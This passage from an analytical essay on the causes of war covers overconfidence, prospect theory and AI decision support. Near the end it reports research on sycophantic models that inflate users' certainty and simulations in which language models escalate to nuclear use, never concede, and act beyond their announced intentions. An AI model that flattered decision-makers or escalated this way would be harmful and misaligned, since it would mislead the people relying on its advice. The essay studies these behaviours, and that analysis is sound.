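None of these studies tested whether governments become more optimistic about war when a rival's strength is harder to judge. The closest evidence is mixed. Moore and Healy's participants were most overprecise before each quiz, when they knew least. The ranges they gave before the quiz contained the right score only 55% of the time, compared with about 85% afterward. But the hardest quizzes also made them underrate themselves relative to other people.

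The officials in Friedman's survey were more overconfident about future events than about present facts. He cautions that the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so this comparison cannot establish why. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were underconfident, especially on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy. Difficulty seems to make people too sure or too cautious depending on how they make and report their judgements. Greater overprecision also does not necessarily mean that each side expects to win.

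### Do biases favour hawks?

In the 2007 essay *Why Hawks Win*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had discovered over the previous forty years and reported that every bias on their list favoured hawks. According to the essay, leaders overrate their chances of success and their control over events. They attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character when circumstances may explain them, and they value a concession less because a rival offers it. They also tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

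They argued that leaders will find hawkish arguments more persuasive than the evidence warrants, not that hawks are always wrong. A rival may really be hostile, and a leader whose thinking is biased can still reach the right answer.

A list like this does not show how strong the biases are or whether they outweigh tendencies in the other direction. People often prefer to leave things as they are, and many judge harm caused by action more severely than equal harm caused by inaction. Both tendencies can favour doves, as can the pessimism that Moore and Healy found on hard tasks. Overprecision can favour either side, depending on what a leader is too sure about.

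Even if most individuals lean towards hawkish choices, governments make many decisions in groups, whose members might correct one another. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), using three large experiments that compared individuals with groups. Some groups had a leader and others decided as equals. The experiments examined the tendencies to discount a rival's offers, to assume that harmful acts are deliberate, and to take risks when facing losses.

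Groups were as biased as individuals, and neither way of organising them made a significant difference. More diverse groups were similarly biased and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne said the results challenged the idea that groups are a cure for bad decisions. Kertzer added that group deliberation would probably not have made Putin less willing to take greater risks after the invasion of Ukraine went badly.

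The experiments did not test overconfidence, and a group may correct some errors better than others. Discussion can help if one member knows that a rival has more troops than the others think, but not if everyone wrongly assumes that the rival acted deliberately. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the Good Judgment Project found that working in teams helped forecasters. But the project's organisers had designed the teams and their incentives to produce accurate forecasts, and cabinets are rarely designed that way.

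### From volunteers to cabinets

Higher stakes might make leaders think more carefully than people answering a survey. Moore and Healy note that people lower their estimates of their own performance when a task is real or about to begin. Friedman accepts that his survey measured quick intuitions, but argues that these intuitions influence later judgement and that leaders often rely on them, as the Bush administration did when it assumed American forces could easily stabilise Iraq.

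Professionals can also remain overoptimistic about projects that matter a great deal to them. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers in charge of medical trials gave their own trials a 72% chance on average of closing on time, but only 13% did. A leader planning a war is in some ways more like these researchers than like the Canadian analysts, who were forecasting what other people would do, because the leader and the researchers are judging plans they want to carry out.

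Feedback may do more than high stakes to reduce overconfidence. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and they soon find out whether it rained. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes intelligence forecasts that explained 76% of the variance in geopolitical outcomes, and reports that greater accountability may account for their accuracy. Leaders seldom start enough wars to learn from the results, and they can blame a defeat on bad luck or disloyal allies. The people they are accountable to may also punish caution as readily as recklessness.

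A leader can benefit from careful advisers only by listening to them, and the advisers may have leanings of their own. At the Center for Political Studies (2022), Kertzer presented a study of 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his colleagues estimated how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were, and they argue that advisers' attitudes to the use of force affect what the state does. If so, a president who chooses mostly hawks cannot count on discussion to offset their views. But hawkishness is different from overconfidence, because an adviser can favour a war while judging its risks accurately.

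The way people reach high office could also make leaders more overconfident than the officials they command. Bold candidates may attract supporters, and people whose gambles succeed may be promoted over equally reckless rivals whose gambles fail. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) used a computer simulation to explore a related possibility among states, and found that overconfidence could be an advantage in war. It can make a state more ambitious and persistent, help it bluff its opponents, and lead it to take risks that succeed often enough to make up for its failures.

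This challenges Gartzke's argument from poker that predictable optimism cannot last. If overconfident states gain more from boldness than they lose in unnecessary wars, they will not learn from experience to be more realistic. The simulation shows how such a bias could survive, but it contains no evidence about whether people who become leaders are more overconfident than others.

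## Prospect theory: taking risks to avoid losses

An overconfident leader fights because he overrates his chances, but a leader who judges his rival and the odds correctly may still choose war if every settlement on offer feels like a loss. He would rather gamble than accept a certain loss, which violates Fearon's assumption that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

Expected-utility theory, the usual economic theory of risky choice, holds that people judge an option by its possible final outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed instead that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The reference point is usually what a person has now, but it can also be what the person expected to have or feels entitled to.

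### How people weigh gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a change *x* as

*v*(*x*) = *x*<sup>0.88</sup> for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25(−*x*)<sup>0.88</sup> for a loss.

The two numbers are medians from an experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The students typically accepted a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could also win them about $200.

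The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. This favours the sure thing when people stand to gain, because the second $50 adds less pleasure than the first, and the gamble when they stand to lose, because the second $50 adds less pain.

People also give small chances too much weight and moderate or large chances too little. The table shows the sure amounts that the typical student found equivalent to a chance of winning or losing $100.

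| Chance | Average result | Sure gain equivalent to a chance of winning $100 | Sure loss equivalent to a chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $8 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $42 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $84 |

The students would pay $8 to avoid a small risk that costs $5 on average. When a loss was likely, they preferred to gamble, and would not pay even $50 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $100. So the theory does not predict that leaders facing losses will always be reckless. A government that sees war as a small risk of disaster may sacrifice too much to avoid it. If it instead sees a rival's future attack as the small risk, it may sacrifice too much to prevent the attack.

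### How much risk a loss can justify

Suppose a state must either give up $50 for certain or accept a 50% chance of losing $100. Leaving aside the distortion of probabilities, the certain loss has a value of −2.25 × 50<sup>0.88</sup>, or about −70. The gamble has a value of half of −2.25 × 100<sup>0.88</sup>, or about −65, so the state prefers the gamble.

Loss aversion has no effect on this choice, because the 2.25 multiplies both scores. The preference for the gamble comes entirely from the exponent, and it is weak. If the possible loss rises from $100 to about $110, the state no longer prefers the gamble. Gambling then costs it $55 on average, so it will pay only about $5 extra for the chance to escape a certain loss of $50. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights raises the limit to about $123 and the extra payment to about $11. Both payments are less than the $20 that war costs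 each state in Fearon's $100 dispute.

### When both sides count the prize as theirs

A settlement can look like a loss to both sides if their claims add up to more than there is to divide. Levy's 1997 review, *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, describes how this could happen. In experiments, people get used to gains almost immediately but to losses slowly. If state A seizes a province from state B, A may soon regard the province as its own while B still regards it as stolen, so any division of it would look like a loss to both.

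These figures apply the value function to the $100 dispute, assuming that each state has an even chance of winning, that war costs each of them $20, and that neither distorts the probabilities. A state that counts the whole $100 as its own sees winning the war as a $20 loss and losing it as a $120 loss. That gamble is as bad to the state as a certain loss of about $67.60, so it will accept a settlement of as little as $32.40.

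| What each state counts as its own | Least it will accept | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| The whole $100 | $32.40 | $35 |
| Half of it | $25.70 | $49 |
| None of it | $10.50 | $79 |
| Risk-neutral state, for comparison | $30 | $40 |

When both states claim everything, the bargaining range shrinks by about $5. It disappears only if fighting costs each state less than about $3.70, or just under $8 with the probability weights included. When each counts only half as its own, the range is wider than Fearon's, because each would feel a defeat far more than a victory. Levy argues more generally that people are drawn towards their reference point. This helps keep the peace if that point is the status quo, but endangers it if that point is something they have lost or hope to get.

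Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, built a fuller model by putting Tversky and Kahneman's value function and a probability weighting function into Fearon's bargaining model. He compared four types of reference point that make sense in bargaining, a comparison he considered critical to showing how prospect theory differs from expected value.

Attitudes to loss can also change the terms of a settlement without causing a war. In an economic model of bargaining between two loss-averse people, Shalev found that the one who minds losses less gets the larger share. The table implies a similar advantage for a state that counts the whole prize as its own, because it will refuse terms that a less demanding state would accept. Any state therefore has reason to claim that the prize has always belonged to it, and its rival cannot easily tell whether the claim is sincere. A state's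 reference point can thus be private information in Fearon's sense, so the informational account could explain some of the wars that prospect theory seems to explain.

### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Fearon accepted that risk-seeking states might have no bargaining range. Powell replied that they would still rather draw lots than fight for the same odds of winning, just as they would over an indivisible prize. He credits Fearon with pointing out that the argument also covers risk-seeking states.

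The worked example supports Powell's argument. Suppose both states count the whole $100 as their own and fighting would cost each only $3. An even split scores about −70 for each state and war about −69, so both would rather fight than split. Drawing lots for the whole $100 scores about −65, so both would prefer that to war. But neither state can trust the other to honour the result if the other loses, so Powell sees the obstacle as a commitment problem.

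The taste for risk still matters. Two risk-neutral states with the same costs could split the $100 evenly, and neither would have reason to break the agreement as long as the balance of power held. The states in the example reject that split, and they cannot enforce the only deal they prefer to war. Their attitude to losses creates a commitment problem they would not otherwise have.

Gartzke considered whether a strong taste for risk might be another rational motive for war, with Attila the Hun as his example, but doubted that it could explain how wars end. If states fight because they like risk, fighting should not make them like it less. They would either fight continually or stop because something outside the war changed their attitude, and that outside factor would be the real explanation.

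Prospect theory gives a partial answer, because it makes willingness to take risks depend on the reference point. Suppose a state has already lost $50 in a war. It can stop, or fight on with an even chance of recovering the $50 or losing $50 more. If it still measures gains and losses from its prewar position, it faces the choice in the first example and fights on. Once it has accepted the loss, it measures from its current position, so fighting on is an even chance of gaining or losing $50. That scores about −20, while stopping scores zero, so the state stops.

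On this view, a war ends when the losing side gets used to what it has lost. Gartzke could still ask why that happens at one time rather than another, and according to Levy the experiments show little about how quickly people adjust or under what conditions. Slow adjustment would at least help explain why states continue wars that are going badly.

### Finding a leader's reference point

Levy predicted from these findings that leaders would take more risks to keep what they have than to gain more. They would take excessive risks to recover what they lost in a defeat, and also to defend what they gained in a success. Levy also predicted that states would find it easier to share out gains than losses, and easier to deter a rival from acting than to make it undo what it has done, since undoing it means giving something up.

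Experimenters have tested the last of these. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* compared the effort that deterrence and compellence needed to obtain compliance in matched situations, and found that deterrence needed less. Expected-utility theory gives no reason to expect a difference unless some outside factor consistently favours deterrence.

Historical tests are harder, because the researcher has to establish what a leader regarded as normal or rightful. Levy wrote that prospect theory doesn't explain how people choose their reference points. A historian who already knows that a leader gambled can look for a reference point that makes not gambling count as a loss, and can usually find one. A fair test would establish the reference point using evidence from before the decision.

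The Suez crisis of 1956 illustrates the difficulty. O'Neill (1998) reports in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that scholars have classed the British and French intervention as risk-seeking, and that the political scientist Rose McDermott classed President Eisenhower's decision to stay out as cautious. Prospect theory plausibly explains the contrast. Egypt had nationalised the canal company, which the British government and French investors had mostly owned, about three months before the attack. The United States had lost nothing comparable.

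Britain and France lost the canal when Egypt seized it, but that doesn't show whether their leaders still saw it as a loss when they attacked. If they had come to accept Egyptian control, retaking the canal would have been a gain, and the theory would have predicted caution. Only records of what they said before the decision could show which view they held. The evidence is better for Japan in 1941, whose leaders plainly saw leaving China as a loss, but Powell's reasoning about declining power can explain their decision without assuming that they favored risk.

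O'Neill objected that choosing the more uncertain course does not show a taste for risk, because a cautious leader will also choose it if it promises enough. In the $100 dispute, a risk-neutral state that is offered $20 will fight, since war is worth $30 to it on average. The same objection applies to another case, in which McDermott counted Eisenhower's lies about American U-2 spy flights as risk-seeking.

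He also argued that the label often has no clear meaning in international politics. To say that someone likes risk, a researcher must compare a gamble with its average result, which requires a scale with equal steps, such as money. Even then, the answer can depend on which scale the researcher picks. O'Neill imagines a person who invests $10,000 for ten years and prefers an even chance of earning 10% or 20% a year to a sure 15%. Measured by rate of return, this investor seems to like risk. But the gamble leaves the investor with about $25,900 or $61,900, and the investor would rather have the average of those sums, about $43,900, for certain, so the same person is cautious when the results are measured in money.

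A government deciding whether to fight cares about territory, prestige and security together, and no one can measure that combination on a scale with equal steps. The $100 dispute avoids this problem only because its prize is money. O'Neill proposed definitions of risk attitude that don't need such a scale, rather than concluding that scholars should abandon the idea. He showed that one of them, combined with R. D. Luce's theory of choice, still implies that people are cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses.

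### How well the findings hold up

The psychological evidence has held up in a large retest. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. When they pooled the countries, the results matched the original for 94% of the questions. When they analyzed each question in each country separately, however, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

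The reflection effect, the switch from caution about gains to risk-seeking about losses, was the weakest finding and the one that matters most for war. It replicated 73% of the time across all the comparisons and countries, while the other five effects replicated in every country. One of the comparisons that tests it held up in only 16% of countries. Ruggeri and colleagues do not count that result against the effect, because participants had no clear preference between the gambles for either gains or losses, and so had no preference to reverse. But two other comparisons that test reflection also failed in some countries.

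Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in the retest, but only 47% fitted prospect theory alone. Expected-utility theory could also account for the other 44%.

Individuals also differ in how often they gamble. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, all 25 students gambled most of the time when a loss was likely, but some did so in 58% of their choices and others in as many as 100%. A student's willingness to gamble over likely gains barely predicted the same student's willingness to gamble over unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of liking or avoiding risk. Scholars who call one leader a risk-taker and another cautious, as some have done with Khrushchev and Brezhnev, may therefore be describing the leaders' situations rather than their personalities.

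Levy thought the laboratory findings were fairly secure, and worried more about applying them to states. Prospect theory describes one person making one choice, whereas foreign policy involves groups of officials and rivals who respond to each other. Kertzer and his colleagues eased part of that worry by finding in experiments that groups were as prone as individuals to take risks when facing losses. Butler's model accounts for how rivals respond, but it cannot show that leaders actually weigh losses as prospect theory describes.

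Professional experience does not seem to remove the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which oil executives showed it when choosing between large hypothetical gains and losses. In their own test of 156 money managers, 53% made a pair of choices that expected-utility theory rules out.

A more serious limitation is that Tversky and Kahneman based their formula on gambles with small stakes. The largest possible loss was $400, and no student had to pay it. Levy notes that people may stop seeking risk when the possible loss is catastrophic.

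## Experiments and simulations: AI advice in decisions about war

A leader who overrates his chances, or who would rather gamble than accept a loss, may now ask software for advice. Decision support, which is software that informs or advises the people who make the final decision, might correct his errors or make them worse. The fear is that he will build his assumptions into his question, and a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) will give a fluent answer that agrees with them. Officials could then trust the answer too much, or use it to justify what they already wanted to do. They would become more confident without learning anything new about the rival.

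In the earlier example of tough and soft rivals, state A should risk the $90 demand only if the chance that B is soft is above two in three. Suppose A's evidence supports a 60% chance. Its leader consults an AI system that judges rivals correctly three times in four, and the system classifies B as soft. If that judgment rests on evidence the leader did not have, he should raise his estimate to about 82% and demand $90. If the system has only repeated his view, his estimate should stay at 60%. A leader who cannot tell which case he is in demands $90 in both, although the demand is justified only in the first.

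A rational leader would discount the advice, as the leader in Davis's model discounts reports from a hawkish intelligence agency. If he knows that the system agrees with him half the time when its own analysis contradicts him, its agreement should raise his estimate only to about 68%. An over-agreeable system therefore misleads only a leader who does not know or forgets how agreeable it is, and his error is then a misperception.

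### What governments use now

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a Cambridge University Press collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war. They expect AI to enter that decision in two ways. Automated defences responding to a cyberattack, or underwater drones clashing, might start a war that no leader chose. Or a decision-support system might predict what a rival will do and recommend a response, leaving the final choice to people.

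They call more direct use of existing systems in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge that this is speculation. They document governments using AI to collect and analyse intelligence, which reaches leaders indirectly. The consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements with defence or technology companies to supply AI for American national security work. One of those companies, Scale AI, advertised its version of Meta's model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. These agreements show that officials can get such tools, but not that any leader has consulted one about starting a war.

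There is better evidence of AI helping to choose targets once a war has begun. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American forces relied heavily on a system called Maven in the war against Iran. Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take.

Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024. These promises rule out letting a machine decide to launch missiles, but they don't prevent a president from taking an AI's advice that the other side is bluffing. Erskine and Miller call such advice a blind spot in international regulation, because negotiators have concentrated on weapons.

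### Whether the question shapes the answer

Language models are sensitive to how a question is worded. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on decisions about nuclear weapons, cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis scenario, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. It also reports a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

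Models can also pick up assumptions from the text of a scenario. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one scenario, the text for a rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Claude Sonnet 4, playing that power, cited this line as a reason to press its advantage immediately.

None of this shows that a model will agree with the leader who consults it. Answers that vary at random would contradict him as often as they supported him. To test for agreement, researchers would have to give a model the same intelligence several times, change only the opinion of the official asking, and count how often the advice followed the opinion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* comes close to this design because it adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios and repeats each run.

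### Whether agreement makes people surer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on its effects, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute where most outside observers thought they were in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either supported their actions or sided with the observers. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation.

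In both experiments, people who dealt with the agreeable AI rated themselves as more in the right than people who dealt with the other AI. The gap was 2.07 points on the rating scale for the imagined disputes and 1.03 points for the live conversations. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from agreement making people surer they were right and how much from disagreement making them less sure.

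Overconfidence is easier to detect when a problem has a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people looked for a hidden rule while a chatbot gave them feedback. Some got feedback meant to confirm their ideas, others got feedback meant to challenge them, and a third group used an unmodified version of GPT. The researchers predicted that confirming feedback would raise confidence even among people who never found the rule. They cited 2025 work by Steve Rathje and colleagues as earlier evidence that agreeable models make people more confident.

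The participants in these experiments were members of the public dealing with private quarrels or puzzles. A president also hears from officials who may contradict the AI, so the danger is probably greater for leaders who shut their officials out, like those Jost described.

### When people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others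 as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answers after AI advice. That chance rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially likely to overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

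But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often correct. The low figure for people with the most background in AI also rests on few participants. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index whose highest scores were close to 0.9, and only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly. A closer measure of good judgement is the share of changes affecting accuracy that were corrections. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share was about half for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with a lot.

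Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. To identify automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could tell when the advice was wrong. They estimate that civilians followed the AI's wrong advice in these rounds 18% of the time and cadets 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians' rates barely differed.

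Cadets study military decision-making and AI, which may explain the difference. But they also differed from the civilians in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, took the test three years earlier, and got 52% of the practice pictures right, compared with 77% for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This rejection rate probably exaggerates people's distrust of machines. AI advice appeared in about 45% of rounds, so 702 civilians with five easier rounds each should have received it about 1,580 times. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 cases, which is close to that total, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct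 advice.

Both kinds of error have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to the deaths of three people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

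A leader deciding whether a rival will back down has no clear evidence to check an AI system's advice against. The system's good record may make bad advice even harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officials who have seen a system answer hundreds of routine questions correctly may be unprepared for it to be wrong about a war.

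Leaders may also follow a model's advice without trusting it. Erskine and Miller argue that people who mistake a model's fluent output for reasoned judgement may treat it as responsible for the result, which lets leaders "off the moral hook". This argument needs testing, but variation between runs would make it easy to get a recommendation to blame. If a system recommends an attack in one run out of five on average, an official who runs it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one recommendation to attack, which he can then show to others.

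Such cover would reduce what a leader personally stands to lose from war. That alone would narrow the bargaining range without removing it, as in the $100 dispute.

### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have tested what models do when they make the decisions themselves. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran several models through simplified conflicts. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and took little account of differences between opponents.

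The models in Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, adapted to their opponents. Each pair played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that model was told the change was unintended.

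| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Average error about opponents, on a scale reaching 1,000 | 6 too aggressive | 55 too aggressive | 43 too restrained |

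At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into a full exchange. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint in its last forecast before GPT-5.2's strike ended the game. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the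 effects of time pressure and story. Even so, an owner who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have had a poor idea of what it would do in the games that had them.

Some of the play resembles what the informational account predicts. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which made it look reliable. But once a crisis had escalated, it usually went further than it had announced. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust.

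GPT-5.2 predicted too much restraint from its opponents, Gemini predicted too much aggression, and Claude's predictions were close to right on average. Governments that relied on such forecasts could therefore misjudge a rival in opposite directions, depending on which model each used.

### What a game between machines leaves out

The models in Payne's games gave orders, whereas a decision-support system gives advice to someone who can ignore it. So the games cannot show how often a recommendation to escalate would persuade a president, or whether officials would notice if something was wrong with it. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

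The instructions also assigned the models roles. One leader had a reputation for taking risks, and some scenarios described a declining power or an opportunity that would soon pass. Payne found that in every game about a shift in power, the models' reasoning called for acting before the balance changed, and he counts this as evidence for theories of preventive war. But the scenarios had already supplied much of that reasoning, so repeating it shows that a model can follow the story and is weaker evidence about how states behave.

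Every game ended with a winner, so a concession could easily look like a step towards defeat. The models' refusal to concede anything would be more worrying in a game where a compromise left both sides better off, as it does in Fearon's dispute.

The models also had nothing to lose. Payne suggests that Kennedy and Khrushchev held back in 1962 partly because they were afraid, and that models may lack the human horror of nuclear weapons. A frightened leader might overrule a model that recommended a limited nuclear strike, or might welcome its calm advice. No people played the same games, so we can't directly measure how much more readily the models escalated than people would have. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* adds that all the games were in English, and its own results suggest that the language can matter.

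An experiment on advice would have to present the same crisis to officials with and without a model's help. It would also need to include cases where the model was wrong, and to record how confident the officials were before and after reading its answer.

### AI as a check on leaders' errors

AI might also correct misjudgements, since some systems now forecast public events very well. In February, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, said its professional forecasters still outperformed AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics such as oil prices, disease outbreaks and restrictions on data centres.

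The newspaper points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world and that the competition's forecasts extended only four months ahead. Metaculus had expected its professionals to stay ahead of AI until about mid-2027, and the Cup did not settle whether they are still ahead. Other evidence supports the Cup's result, though. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own set of questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company accepts that machines now forecast almost as well as skilled people, but compares the machines' tournament successes to "exhibition results".

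Governments have begun to buy such forecasts. Mantic, a British firm that makes them, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times reports that one company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while a team of superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000.

Developers can also have a system practise forecasting past events in a way no leader can. They can show it only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and try again as often as they like. The system then gets quick feedback, as weather forecasters do. This practice should work better for elections and prices than for wars, which offer far fewer cases.

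In the model of tough and soft rivals, better forecasting would reduce the wars that come from misperception but leave many of those that come from private information. If A overrates the share of soft rivals, an accurate forecaster would correct the figure, and A might make the safe demand instead of the risky one. If A already has the share right, it still makes the risky demand when the odds favour it, because the forecaster cannot tell which kind of rival A faces.

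If both sides asked similar AI systems who would win, their estimates might also converge, which would make mutual optimism less likely. This depends on both governments using mostly public information. If each added its own military secrets, the forecasts could still differ, and each government might be more confident in its own.

Leaders also need conditional forecasts, which the competitions seldom test. They have to know how a rival will respond to a particular demand, and how it would respond to a smaller one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI did significantly worse on such questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the post thought AI had probably not yet caught up with the best human forecasters.

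A leader could also tell an AI system to argue against his plan. This might help, since people in the experiments on personal disputes were less convinced that they were in the right after receiving a less agreeable response. Such criticism could be useful because Kertzer and his colleagues found that group discussion did little to reduce hawkish biases. But the leader would have to ask for the criticism and take it more seriously than American officials took the inspectors' reports on Iraq.

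Payne proposes using models to test plans, because they can play through thousands of crises that no one could stage with people. He adds that researchers must first establish where the models do and don't reason like human leaders. In his own results, the three models never made a concession, so a government that used them to stand in for its rival might give up on negotiations that could have succeeded.

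## Strategic analyses: hidden AI progress and wars to stop a rival

Governments could also go to war over AI itself, to stop a rival from building a system that would make it much stronger. Published analyses of this danger mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outdoes people across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. No such war has happened, so the analyses rely on theory and on comparisons with nuclear weapons. In those that explain why a state would attack, the reason is mostly a commitment problem, even when secrecy is also a concern.

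### Promises no one could enforce

Delaney accepts in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that secret algorithms make bargaining harder, but considers commitment problems the greater danger. A country that built superintelligence alone might become so powerful that no one could hold it to earlier agreements. Other countries would have little reason to fight if it could guarantee that it would not dominate them and would share the new wealth, but Delaney fears they may attack because it can't. More openness might not help, since a country that learns more about a rival's AI may become more worried.

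Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also start from a shift in power. They think superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly", for example by revealing where its rivals' nuclear submarines are or stopping their missiles. As precedents for preventive action, they recall that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this threat mutual assured AI malfunction and argue that it could keep the peace by discouraging such bids.

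In this account, secrecy weakens deterrence but does not create the motive to attack. A state cannot threaten a project it does not know about, so Hendrycks and his co-authors want more transparency about data centres. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that a state could define reliable signs that a rival was close to superintelligence. She adds that there may be no clear threshold, and that a state with such a system would still have to integrate it into its armed forces.

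Hendrycks and colleagues give a second motive for sabotage, which does not depend on a shift in power. A state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state, so rivals might want to stop a project even if they trusted the government behind it. A promise to be careful would not reassure them, because the builders could be sincere but wrong about whether they could control the system.

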